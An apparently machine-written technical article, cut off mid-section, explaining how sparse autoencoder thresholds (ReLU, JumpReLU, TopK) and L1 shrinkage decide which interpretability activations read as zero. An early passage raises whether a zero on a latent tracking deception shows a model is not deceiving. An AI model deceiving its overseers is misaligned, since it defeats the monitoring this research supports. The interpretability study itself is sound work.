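# Zero activations and floor effects in interpretability measurements

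## What does a zero activation record?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is computing from the numbers inside it. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite those numbers as a list of concepts, each with a strength. Nearly all the strengths are zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million concepts, and on average fewer than 300 of them had a strength above zero for a given token (a word or part of a word).

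Some of the entries responded to deception and power-seeking. Whether a zero on the deception entry shows that the model is not deceiving anyone depends on what produced the zero.

### Activation vectors and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. Each number is the output of one neuron or, in some parts of the network, just one coordinate of the vector. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) studies two small open models whose activation vectors have 2,048 numbers.

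*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that concepts in large language models rarely seemed to have their own neurons, and that many neurons responded to several unrelated things. The paper instead treats a concept as a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that the model adds to the activation vector, scaled by how strongly the concept is present. To measure the concept, a researcher takes the dot product of the vector and that direction, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

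Vectors of *n* numbers can point in at most *n* directions that are all at right angles to one another. But the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so a model can store many more concepts than it has neurons if their directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition. It is useful when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is present on only a few inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five concepts with two numbers. When the concepts were usually present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged like lines from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners.

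Concepts in the pentagon interfere with each other because their directions overlap. Directions to neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while directions to corners two steps apart have a dot product of −0.81. If concept A is absent and its neighbour is present at strength 1, measuring A gives 0.31. If A and the concept two corners away are both present at strength 1, measuring A gives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is lower than when A was absent. Overlaps in a real model can be far smaller because its directions are spread over thousands of dimensions, but it also has many more concepts whose overlaps can add up.

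### From activation vector to reported value

Researchers don't know the model's directions in advance, so an SAE has to learn a set of them from examples. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million learned directions. The paper calls each learned unit a latent and keeps the word "feature" for concepts the model itself may use. Many other papers say "feature" for both, which makes it easy to forget that latents might not match the model's concepts.

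Given an activation vector x, an SAE computes three things in order:

- the pre-activations, π(x) = W_enc x + b_enc
- the reported activations, f(x) = σ(π(x))
- the reconstruction, x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Row *i* of W_enc is the encoder direction of latent *i*, and the latent's pre-activation is the dot product of that direction with the input, plus a fixed bias. The activation function σ keeps pre-activations above the threshold θ and replaces all others with zero. The threshold varies by design. Gemma Scope's SAEs learn a separate positive threshold for each latent, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same scheme for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Column *i* of W_dec is the latent's decoder direction, the pattern it adds to the reconstruction when it fires.

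The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. Training reduces this error while limiting the number of active latents, and these two aims conflict. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, so the reconstructions missed up to 35% of it.

In a made-up model with three neurons, an SAE latent tracks bridges. Its encoder direction is (0.6, −0.2, 0.8), its bias is −0.3 and its threshold is 1.0. On the last token of "Golden Gate Bridge", the activation vector is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). The dot product is 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.8, and adding the bias gives 1.5. This is above the threshold, so the latent outputs 1.5 and the SAE adds 1.5 times the decoder direction to its reconstruction. The table compares this token with two others.

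| Token | Activation vector | Dot product | Pre-activation | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bridge" | (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "harbour" | (1.0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "invoice" | (−2.0, 0.0, 0.5) | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0 |

"Harbour" falls a little short of the threshold and "invoice" points the other way, but both are reported as zero. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder's output both determines whether a latent counts as active and estimates how strongly. An output of zero marks the latent as inactive but gives no estimate of strength.

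The zero also doesn't affect the model, which continues to compute with x rather than the SAE's reconstruction of it. If the bridge latent's decoder direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the vector for "harbour" still has a component of 1.0 along that direction, which later layers can use. In the SAE's decomposition of x, that component must come from other latents or the reconstruction error.

### Five readings of a zero

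A researcher who finds the bridge latent at zero could explain it in any of these ways:

- The concept is absent. The text has nothing to do with bridges and the model is not representing one.
- The concept is present below the threshold. The model may represent it weakly, or interference from other concepts may have pulled the measurement down, as happened to the 0.19 in the pentagon.
- The concept is present with negative sign. A model could store "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" as opposite ends of one line, an example that Wieciech and colleagues use. A latent for the high end then reports zero at the low end, just as it does when pressure is not at issue. How many concepts work like this is uncertain: in a blinded audit of latents, the same researchers rarely found two sides that a reader could name as opposites.
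- Other latents carry the concept. A more specific latent may have taken over the general one's work (absorption), or several latents may express the concept jointly. Templeton and colleagues imagine one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state, which together pick out New York City.
- The dictionary has no latent for the concept. Strictly speaking, there is then no zero to interpret, only a search in which nothing suitable fires.

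The last case is fairly common. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. For each borough, they took the five most active latents on the last token of a prompt naming it, and a human rater judged whether a machine-written description of any of the five specifically indicated that borough. A latent that fired too weakly to reach the top five would have counted as missing, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher. Rarity explains much of the gap, since concepts that appeared less often in the training text needed a larger dictionary before a latent for them appeared.

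A dictionary's nominal size can also be misleading. About 65% of the latents in that largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. A zero from one of these dead latents gives almost no information about the input, because the latent outputs zero whatever the input is.

### Detection limits

Suppose a laboratory tests tap water for lead with a method that cannot detect less than 1 microgram per litre, and reports anything lower as 0. If a sample contains no lead, statisticians call its 0 a structural zero, because even a better instrument would find none. A sample with 0.6 micrograms per litre is also reported as 0, but because its lead is below the method's detection limit.

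A floor effect occurs when an instrument reports different low values as the same minimum, so the differences between them are lost. For example, if a household filter cuts lead from 0.9 to 0.2 micrograms but the test reports both amounts as 0, the filter appears to do nothing.

If the laboratory records each low sample as "below 1", the data are censored. The exact values of those samples are lost, but a reader can still count how many fell below the limit. If the laboratory records only the samples in which it detected lead, the data are truncated, and a reader can't tell how many samples it tested.

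An SAE's output is censored in this sense. For a latent with a known threshold θ, a reported zero means only that the pre-activation was at or below θ. The output becomes truncated when someone drops the zeros. Templeton and colleagues dropped them when they plotted how strongly the Golden Gate Bridge latent and three others fire, which is reasonable when zeros far outnumber the other values. Such a plot can show whether the bridge is present in the text when the latent is active, but it leaves out texts where the bridge is present and the latent is inactive.

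### Looking behind the zero

An SAE computes every pre-activation before it discards any, so anyone who has the weights of both the model and the SAE can print the values behind the zeros. A chemist, by contrast, needs a better method to measure anything below the detection limit. Google DeepMind published the Gemma Scope weights for general use, but for a proprietary model, outsiders depend on what the company releases.

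In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) bypassed the threshold when they looked for latents that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. They measured the activation vector along each latent's decoder direction rather than using the latent's reported activation. They hypothesized that the direction encodes position whether or not the value exceeds the threshold.

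Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" with versions that added one to five adjectives. Typically between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the noun went to zero, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. They then examined the pre-activations of the lost latents that had been active at some earlier point in the model's computation. In the small Gemma model they analysed most closely, about 80% of these latents had pre-activations on the noun within one threshold of zero on either side, and only a few were strongly negative.

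That makes a strong opposite sign an unlikely explanation for most of those zeros, but it doesn't distinguish between the other explanations. A latent might have stopped activating because the adjective removed something it tracked, such as a noun directly after "a", in which case the zero would be correct.

A pre-activation of 0.6 is also not a small amount of a concept in the way that 0.6 micrograms is a small amount of lead. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split any such linear measurement into three parts:

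measurement = signal from the concept + cross-talk from other concepts + residual

The researcher sees only the sum, so the 0.6 on "harbour" might come from a weak bridge signal or from boats and water, whose directions overlap with the bridge direction. SAE designers set thresholds above zero for this reason. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice with a toy case in which the pre-activation is low, but not always negative, when the concept is absent, so a cut-off at zero would let some false positives through. Chemists would remove a laboratory's detection limit if they could, but an SAE's threshold is useful because it filters out interference, although it sometimes removes a real signal too.

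Some zero activations don't record whether concepts were absent or cancelled each other out. Shi and colleagues describe a model that stores two concepts in a single number *h*, one adding 1 to it and the other subtracting 1. When both are present, *h* is 0, just as when neither is. If each concept appears independently in one input in a hundred, both appear together in one input in ten thousand. Three concepts stored in a plane at 120 degrees to one another also cancel when all three are equally strong. The activation vector is then identical to that of an input with none of them, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

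## How do ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK decide which activations become zero?

On the word "harbour", the bridge latent had a pre-activation of 0.6, but its activation was zero because its JumpReLU threshold was 1.0. A ReLU SAE, which zeroes only negative values, would have output 0.6. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents per token, would have output 0.6 only if that was among the largest pre-activations for the token. What a zero implies about the pre-activation therefore depends on which activation function σ the SAE uses.

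### ReLU and JumpReLU

Early SAEs, including those of Templeton and colleagues, used the rectified linear unit:

ReLU(z) = z if z > 0, and 0 otherwise

ReLU sets an activation to zero when the pre-activation is 0 or below, and this threshold is the same for every latent and every input. A ReLU latent can still stay at zero for weak signals, because the pre-activation includes a bias. With a bias of −0.3, the latent is inactive until the dot product of the input and its encoder weights exceeds 0.3. But the bias also lowers every nonzero activation by 0.3, so a ReLU SAE can't raise the level at which a latent fires without also changing its activation values when it does.

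JumpReLU adds a threshold that affects only the decision to fire:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Gemma Scope's SAEs use JumpReLU, with a learned threshold θ for each latent that stays the same for every input. JumpReLU sets values at or below θ to zero, so an active latent's activation is always larger than its θ.

The size of θ is hard to interpret without the bias. The bridge latent's threshold is 1.0 and its bias is −0.3, so it fires when the dot product exceeds 1.3. If training had raised both numbers by 0.5, exactly the same inputs would activate it. A similar effect may explain an odd result in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which compared SAEs trained to have different average numbers of active latents. The JumpReLU thresholds were higher in SAEs with more active latents, though one would expect them to be lower. The encoder biases were higher too, and the paper suggests that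 the thresholds were partly compensating for them.

Thresholds are also hard to compare between layers, because the length of activation vectors can vary by orders of magnitude from layer to layer (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). A threshold of 5 is stricter for short vectors than for long ones. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) plotted the thresholds of Gemma Scope's SAEs for the smallest Gemma 2 model and found that they seem to increase with depth, but this doesn't necessarily mean that SAEs on later layers miss more.

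### Gated encoders

The gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced shortly before JumpReLU SAEs, makes two calculations for each latent. Leaving out a constant that the encoder first subtracts from x, they are:

- the gate, which is open if w_gate · x + b_gate > 0
- the magnitude, ReLU(w_mag · x + b_mag)

The latent's activation equals the estimated magnitude if the gate is open and zero if it is closed. The activation can therefore be zero even when the estimated magnitude is positive.

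To save parameters, the two calculations share a direction, with w_mag equal to w_gate multiplied by a positive number ρ. This makes the gated encoder equivalent to JumpReLU. Multiplying the gate's condition by ρ gives w_mag · x + ρb_gate > 0. Adding b_mag to both sides and rearranging gives

w_mag · x + b_mag > b_mag − ρb_gate

The left side is the pre-activation of an ordinary encoder, and the right side is a threshold, θ = b_mag − ρb_gate. For example, let ρ = 2, b_gate = −0.5 and b_mag = 0.2, so that θ = 1.2. If w_gate · x is 0.4, the gate's value is −0.1 and it stays closed, while the magnitude is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. JumpReLU also gives zero here, since 1.0 is below 1.2. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs learn their thresholds from different losses, but in both, a zero means that the pre-activation did not exceed the latent's own fixed limit. (If the formula gives a negative θ, the ReLU in the magnitude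 calculation puts the limit at 0.)

### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The table applies three of the rules to five latents on one token.

| Latent | Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU, θ = 1 | TopK, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
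| E | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Under TopK, latent D is zero only because E fired more strongly. If E had been at 0.5, D's activation would have been 1.6 with the same pre-activation. The zero does show that D's pre-activation was no higher than the weakest activation kept on the same token. Here that upper bound is 3.0, so D could still have had a strong signal.

TopK can keep weak latents active on a token where the model's activations contain little information, because no stronger latents outrank them. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the beginning-of-sequence token, on which TopK uses as many latents as on any other token.

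Fixed limits and rankings also respond differently to the length of the activation vector. The vector for "harbour" was (1.0, 0.5, 0.5). Doubling it would raise the bridge latent's pre-activation from 0.6 to 1.5, as high as on "Bridge" itself, and the latent would fire. Under TopK, the ranking would stay the same apart from the effect of biases, because every latent's dot product would double. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes this geometrically. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires for everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a TopK latent fires within a wedge of directions. In the paper's synthetic data, some concepts needed more latents to describe than others, and TopK reconstructed a concept poorly when it needed more than k.

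BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. During training, it pools the pre-activations of all the tokens in a batch and keeps the largest ones, k per token on average. One of Bussmann and colleagues' set-ups had 4,096 tokens per batch, 12,288 latents and k = 32, so it kept 131,072 of about 50 million values. One SAE activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

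In BatchTopK training, a latent's activation on one text can depend on the other texts in the batch. To avoid this after training, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold, θ. They take the smallest positive activation that survived in each of a number of batches and set θ to the average. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trains with BatchTopK and then applies a fixed threshold. After training, a BatchTopK SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent.

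A shared limit can be too high for some latents and too low for others. *Sparse but Wrong* found this problem in BatchTopK SAEs. It suggests that JumpReLU handles large numbers of active latents better because each latent has its own threshold, which can settle near the right cut-off.

### Where a JumpReLU threshold comes from

A JumpReLU SAE learns its thresholds by minimising

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

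The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents and λ is the price of each one. Training normally works by nudging each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, but nudging θ usually does nothing, because no pre-activation lies between the old threshold and the new one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got around this by considering the average loss over all inputs, which does change smoothly. For latent *i*, with decoder direction dᵢ, its gradient is

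∂E[L]/∂θᵢ = (E[Iᵢ(x) | πᵢ(x) = θᵢ] − λ) · pᵢ(θᵢ), where Iᵢ(x) = 2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂)

Raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off on inputs where it was only just active. Iᵢ measures how much worse the reconstruction gets on those inputs, λ is how much the sparsity penalty falls when one fewer latent is active, and pᵢ(θᵢ) reflects how common such inputs are. Training raises the threshold if λ is larger than Iᵢ and lowers it if λ is smaller. The gradient estimate uses only tokens whose pre-activation falls in a narrow window around the current threshold.

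The formula simplifies for an isolated latent, meaning one whose direction no other latent helps to reconstruct. Suppose its decoder direction has length 1 and the activation vector contains that direction with strength z. Keeping the latent reconstructs this part of the vector and costs λ. Dropping it leaves an error of length z, which costs z². Keeping it is worthwhile only if z² is greater than λ, so

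θ = √λ

The gradient leads to the same threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat a latent exactly at its threshold as half active, so the reconstruction is missing half of the latent's contribution and Iᵢ = 2θ × θ/2 = θ². Setting this equal to λ gives θ = √λ.

With λ = 1 the threshold is 1, as in the table above. Dropping latent C adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the error, less than the penalty of 1 for keeping it. Dropping D would add 2.56, so D stays active. If λ were 4, the threshold would be 2 and D would also be zero, even though the model and the text were the same.

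Real latents overlap, which changes their thresholds. Suppose that whenever a latent is near its threshold, other active latents already supply 20% of what it would add. Switching it on then reduces the squared error by only 0.6θ², because it overshoots slightly. Its threshold is therefore √(λ/0.6), about 1.3 times as high as in the isolated case, so it needs a stronger signal to activate.

Researchers usually choose λ to get a particular number of active latents. To compare JumpReLU with SAEs that had 16, 32 or 64 active latents on Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used values of λ from 0.001 to 0.02. For an isolated latent, the threshold at the highest λ would be about 4.5 times the threshold at the lowest. McDougall and colleagues replace the fixed penalty per latent with a penalty on the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target. On a token with fewer active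 latents than the target, activating another one lowers the penalty. They also penalize latents that fire very often, which may raise the threshold especially for common concepts.

These losses don't refer to concepts. A chemist can set a detection limit for lead by testing samples known to contain none and seeing how high the readings go. Similarly, a researcher could choose θ by running a latent on texts with and without its concept, but SAE training doesn't use texts labeled this way. The basic loss adds the same penalty λ for an active deception latent as for an active comma latent, and a missed activation raises the loss only by increasing the reconstruction error. A latent's threshold might still separate texts with its concept from texts without it well, but a researcher would have to test that.

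### The case for a threshold

SAE designers add thresholds to remove the false positives that interference causes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues quantify this with a toy model in an appendix to the gated SAE paper. When a concept is off, the measurement along its direction is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, to represent interference. When the concept is on, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

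If a ReLU latent's threshold is at 0, it fires on half of the inputs where the concept is absent. Moving the threshold to 1 removes most of these false positives, but ReLU then also subtracts 1 from the remaining activations, so a true strength of 2 comes out as 1. Doubling the output corrects that value but distorts the others, turning 1.5 into 1 and 2.5 into 3. A JumpReLU latent with θ = 1 outputs 1.5, 2 and 2.5 correctly.

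The toy model also shows what the threshold costs. The last column assumes that the concept is on in 1% of inputs.

| Threshold | Fires when concept is off | Zero when concept is on | False activations per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.003% | 50 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 16 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 4.5 |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues assume for simplicity that the concept is on half the time, and at that rate a threshold of 1 works well. They acknowledge that real concepts are probably much rarer. If the concept is on only 1% of the time, most activations are false with a threshold of 1. Raising the threshold to 2 makes a smaller share of them false but misses half of the real cases. The numbers are arbitrary, and the researchers stress that they haven't tested the model empirically and that real SAEs can also adjust their directions to reduce interference. But wherever the two distributions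 overlap, a higher threshold makes activations more reliable and zeros less reliable.

SAE designers have mostly tested the nonzero activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, and found that JumpReLU reconstructed the model's activations at least as well as the others for the same number of active latents. Five people also rated 405 latents from 81 SAEs and found the three kinds about equally interpretable. The raters looked at examples on which each latent had fired. This kind of study can reveal a latent that fires for unrelated things, but not one that is zero on half the texts containing its concept.

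### What recent SAEs use

JumpReLU and TopK are both currently used. The table compares three recent sets of SAEs. Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), and a separate group at Alibaba trained the SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

| Source | Models | Rule | Active latents per token | Pre-activation behind a zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
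| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 | JumpReLU | targets from 10 to 150 | at or below the latent's own θ |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | TopK | 50 or 100 | no higher than the weakest survivor on that token |
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | JumpReLU | targets of 80 or 160 | at or below the latent's own θ |

Researchers studying Qwen3 could therefore encounter both kinds of zero within one model family, depending on whether they use the base model or the version trained to follow instructions. The same two rules appear in transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict the output of one part of a model from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists open transcoders of both types.

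The released weights of a JumpReLU SAE include a threshold for each latent. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) recomputed the pre-activations of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 latents and applied these thresholds. Doing this correctly requires following the release's conventions. Many SAEs subtract the decoder's bias from the activation vector before encoding it, but the Gemma Scope weights already account for this, so subtracting it again would shift the pre-activations and could switch the wrong latents on or off. TopK weights contain no threshold, so a researcher has to compute every latent's pre-activation on a given token and rank them to find the cutoff.

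### Further cuts by dashboards and stored data

Many researchers first see a latent on a dashboard, a page that collects examples of what activates it. The website Neuronpedia shows each latent's top activations and its density, the share of tokens on which it fires. One Neuronpedia dashboard, for a latent that promotes the word "dashboard", uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. The latent's density is 0.003%, which would be roughly 90 active tokens. The page lists the SAE's architecture as JumpReLU but its activation function as ReLU, so a reader who relied on the second entry would think the threshold for a nonzero activation was 0.

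A page that shows only a latent's 20 strongest examples omits texts that activated it more weakly, just as it omits texts that didn't activate it at all. Automatic descriptions of latents can have the same limitation. One of Neuronpedia's methods gives a language model the strongest examples, each with 24 tokens around the peak, and asks for a concise explanation. The explanation describes what the latent responds to most strongly, which may be narrower than everything that activates it.

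Similarly, a latent can be active on a token and still not appear in Neuronpedia's token search results, because the search shows only the top latents for each token and lets users filter out those that fire too often.

Saving only some activations can lose more information than hiding them in a dashboard, because the discarded values may no longer exist anywhere. Tiny Activation Dashboard, an open-source tool indexed on Ecosyste.ms, can save only each latent's maximum-activation examples to a database file. That file is truncated, so if a text is missing from it, readers can't tell whether the latent was weakly active on the text, inactive, or never run on it.

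*Qwen-Scope* uses latents to compare test sets for language models. For each question, the Qwen team record which latents are above zero on the last token, and combine these lists into a "footprint" of the test set. The footprint leaves out how strongly each latent fired, as well as any latent that was active only earlier in the question. Because the SAEs use TopK, it also leaves out every latent that ranked below the top 50 or 100 on the last token. Two test sets could therefore draw on the same concept without their footprints showing the overlap, if other latents always ranked higher in one of them.

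## How does a sparsity penalty weaken activations or remove them altogether?

In a JumpReLU or TopK SAE, a latent that isn't set to zero outputs its full pre-activation. Many older SAEs set some latents to zero and also make the remaining activations too small, because they were trained with an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of a token's activations to the loss.

Unlike the number of active latents, this total changes smoothly, so ordinary training can reduce it. Unfortunately, an SAE can lower it either by switching latents off or by turning down the ones that are on.

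### The penalty on a single latent

Suppose a latent's decoder direction has length 1, the activation vector contains that direction with strength g, and no other latent helps to reconstruct it. If the latent outputs a, the reconstruction misses g − a, and the loss is

(g − a)² + λa

The slope of this loss with respect to a is −2(g − a) + λ. Setting the slope to zero gives

a = g − λ/2

If g is below λ/2, the formula gives a negative number, which a ReLU latent can't output. The loss then increases as a increases from 0, so the best output is 0.

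Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with g = 1 and λ = 1. Outputs of 1 and 0 both give a total loss of 1, the first entirely from the penalty and the second entirely from the squared error. An output of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which is the minimum, so training settles there.

The table compares an L1 penalty with the fixed penalty per active latent used to train JumpReLU SAEs. The λ values are chosen so that both penalties reduce any activation below 1 to zero.

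| True strength g | Output under L1, λ = 2 | Share lost under L1 | Output under a price per latent, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 83% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 5 |

The zeros are the same, but L1 also subtracts 1 from every active value. This preserves the differences between active values but distorts their ratios. If a concept has a strength of 5 in one text and 2 in another, its activations are 4 and 1, so it appears four times as strong in the first text when it is really 2.5 times as strong. Later cut-offs also become stricter than they look, because a researcher who ignores activations below 0.5 as noise is ignoring strengths below 1.5.

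An SAE could lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction by halving its activations and doubling the length of its decoder directions. To prevent this, researchers either fix the length of every decoder direction at 1 or multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction when they compute the penalty.

The lasso, a form of linear regression dating from 1996, penalises the absolute size of the regression coefficients. This sets some coefficients to exactly zero and makes the others too small, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. With a fixed dictionary, finding the best L1-penalised activations for one activation vector is a lasso problem in which no coefficient may be negative. The vector is the outcome, the decoder directions are the predictors and the activations are the coefficients. One remedy in statistics is to refit the coefficients of the predictors that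 the lasso selected, this time without the penalty. This corrects the coefficients that were too small, but any predictor that the lasso dropped stays at zero.

### Shrinkage in trained SAEs

In 2024, two researchers looked for shrinkage in SAEs they had trained on each layer of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. Their loss divided the squared error by d, the number of coordinates in the activation vector, which gives the penalty more relative weight. With a penalty coefficient c, the amount subtracted from each activation becomes cd/2 instead of λ/2. They used c = 0.002 and d = 512, so the one-latent calculation predicts that the penalty subtracts 0.512 from every activation and sets any below 0.512 to zero.

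In the first five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original vectors, compared with 99.5% in the last layer.

Some of the missing length may not be shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an imperfect SAE produces shorter vectors even if it doesn't systematically underestimate what it captures. If its squared error is 19% of the originals' squared length, its reconstructions will be about √0.81 = 90% as long as the originals.

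The two researchers then applied the statisticians' remedy by freezing the encoder, so that the same latents fired on the same tokens, and retraining the decoder without the penalty, along with a scaling factor for each latent. The reconstructions in the first five layers grew to 92–98% of the original length, so shrinkage had caused at least part of the shortfall. The squared error fell by about 9%.

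Replacing the language model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions raises its perplexity, meaning that it predicts text less well. The refitted decoder removed about 24% of this increase. The scaling factors alone reduced the reconstruction error by 6% and the increase in perplexity by 16%. Neither method could bring back an activation that the encoder had set to zero. When the researchers retrained the encoder as well, so many latents fired that the SAE lost much of its sparsity.

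The calculation predicts the same loss whether a latent fires often or rarely. But in the layer studied most closely, latents that fired more often needed larger corrections, with a correlation of 0.57 between the size of the correction and the logarithm of the firing frequency. Adding 0.512 to every active latent would therefore not have restored the true values.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues defined a measure that separates shrinkage from other reconstruction errors. The relative reconstruction bias, γ, is the number by which one should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the originals. It equals

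γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

where E is the average over tokens. An SAE without bias has γ = 1, even if its reconstructions are imperfect, and shrinkage brings γ below 1. For the latent that outputs 0.5 instead of 1, γ is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

Strong activations dominate this average. Suppose a concept occurs equally often with strengths 0.4, 1 and 5, and λ is 1. The SAE outputs 0, 0.5 and 4.5, so

γ = (0 + 0.25 + 20.25) / (0 + 0.5 + 22.5) = 0.89

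This looks like a loss of 11%, although the middle activation has lost half its strength and the weakest has dropped to 0. The weakest doesn't affect γ, because an output of 0 adds nothing to either sum. So a γ close to 1 is good evidence that the surviving activations are about the right size overall, but it doesn't measure how many real signals the SAE has set to zero.

### Attempts to remove shrinkage

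The gated SAE was designed to solve this problem by applying the L1 penalty only to the gate and learning the magnitude from the reconstruction error alone. Because the penalty could push the gate's pre-activations down indefinitely, the loss also includes the error in reconstructing the input from those pre-activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated SAEs on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B and found a γ of about 1, whereas ordinary SAEs had a γ below 1 that fell further as λ rose.

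They also tested whether correcting the activation sizes was enough. They took ordinary SAEs trained on the one-layer model, froze the encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the gated SAEs' advantage in reconstruction. They concluded that the rest of the advantage came from better directions. The L1 penalty had affected which patterns the latents detected as well as how strongly they responded, so rescaling can't fully repair an ordinary SAE.

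TopK avoids the L1 penalty by directly limiting the number of active latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested for shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents, then solving for the activations that would give the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs, the improved activations were larger on average than the originals, as expected if L1 had shrunk them. In TopK SAEs, they were no more likely to be larger than smaller. Correcting the activations closed only part of the gap between the two kinds of SAE.

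Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated this test on a toy model that stores 32 concepts in eight numbers, with ten of the concepts stored so weakly that they are effectively dropped. Correcting the L1 SAE's activations raised them by 22.5% and recovered 91% of its reconstruction gap, while the TopK SAE's activations changed by only −0.05%. In this model, understated activations explain most of the L1 SAE's extra error. The experiments on language models, where the directions matter too, are a better guide to the SAEs that researchers use.

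Another method, p-annealing, penalizes a^p instead of a, and lowers p from 1 towards 0 during training. With p = 0.5, raising an activation from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.24, so shrinking a strong activation reduces the penalty only slightly. *Aligned Training* (2026) tested the method on Pythia-160M and found that at most about 73% of the latents ever fired, and the rest were dead. Combining p-annealing with the paper's own training method brought the share of dead latents close to zero.

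A penalty on activation size can also be useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the direction along which a model's activations vary most. A TopK SAE can represent a component of length 10 along this direction with one latent pointing the same way, with activation 10. It can also use two latents at 60 degrees on either side, each with activation 10, because their sideways parts cancel. Both solutions reconstruct the component perfectly, and the TopK loss does not penalise the second for its larger total activation, so SAEs trained from different random starting points can find different sets of latents.

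The paper added a small L1 penalty, which favours the single latent, to TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, and the SAEs' latents became more alike. By the calculation above, however, such a penalty would also bring back some shrinkage.

### Crosscoders and missing decoder directions

In crosscoders, an L1 penalty can shrink a latent's decoder vector to zero, and researchers initially took these zeros as evidence about what a model had learned.

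*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders partly to compare a base model, trained to predict text, with the chat model finetuned from it. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder describes both sets of activations with one dictionary of latents. Each latent has a single activation f, computed from both models, but two decoder directions, d_base and d_chat. The crosscoder reconstructs the base model's activations by summing f times d_base over all latents, and the chat model's by summing f times d_chat.

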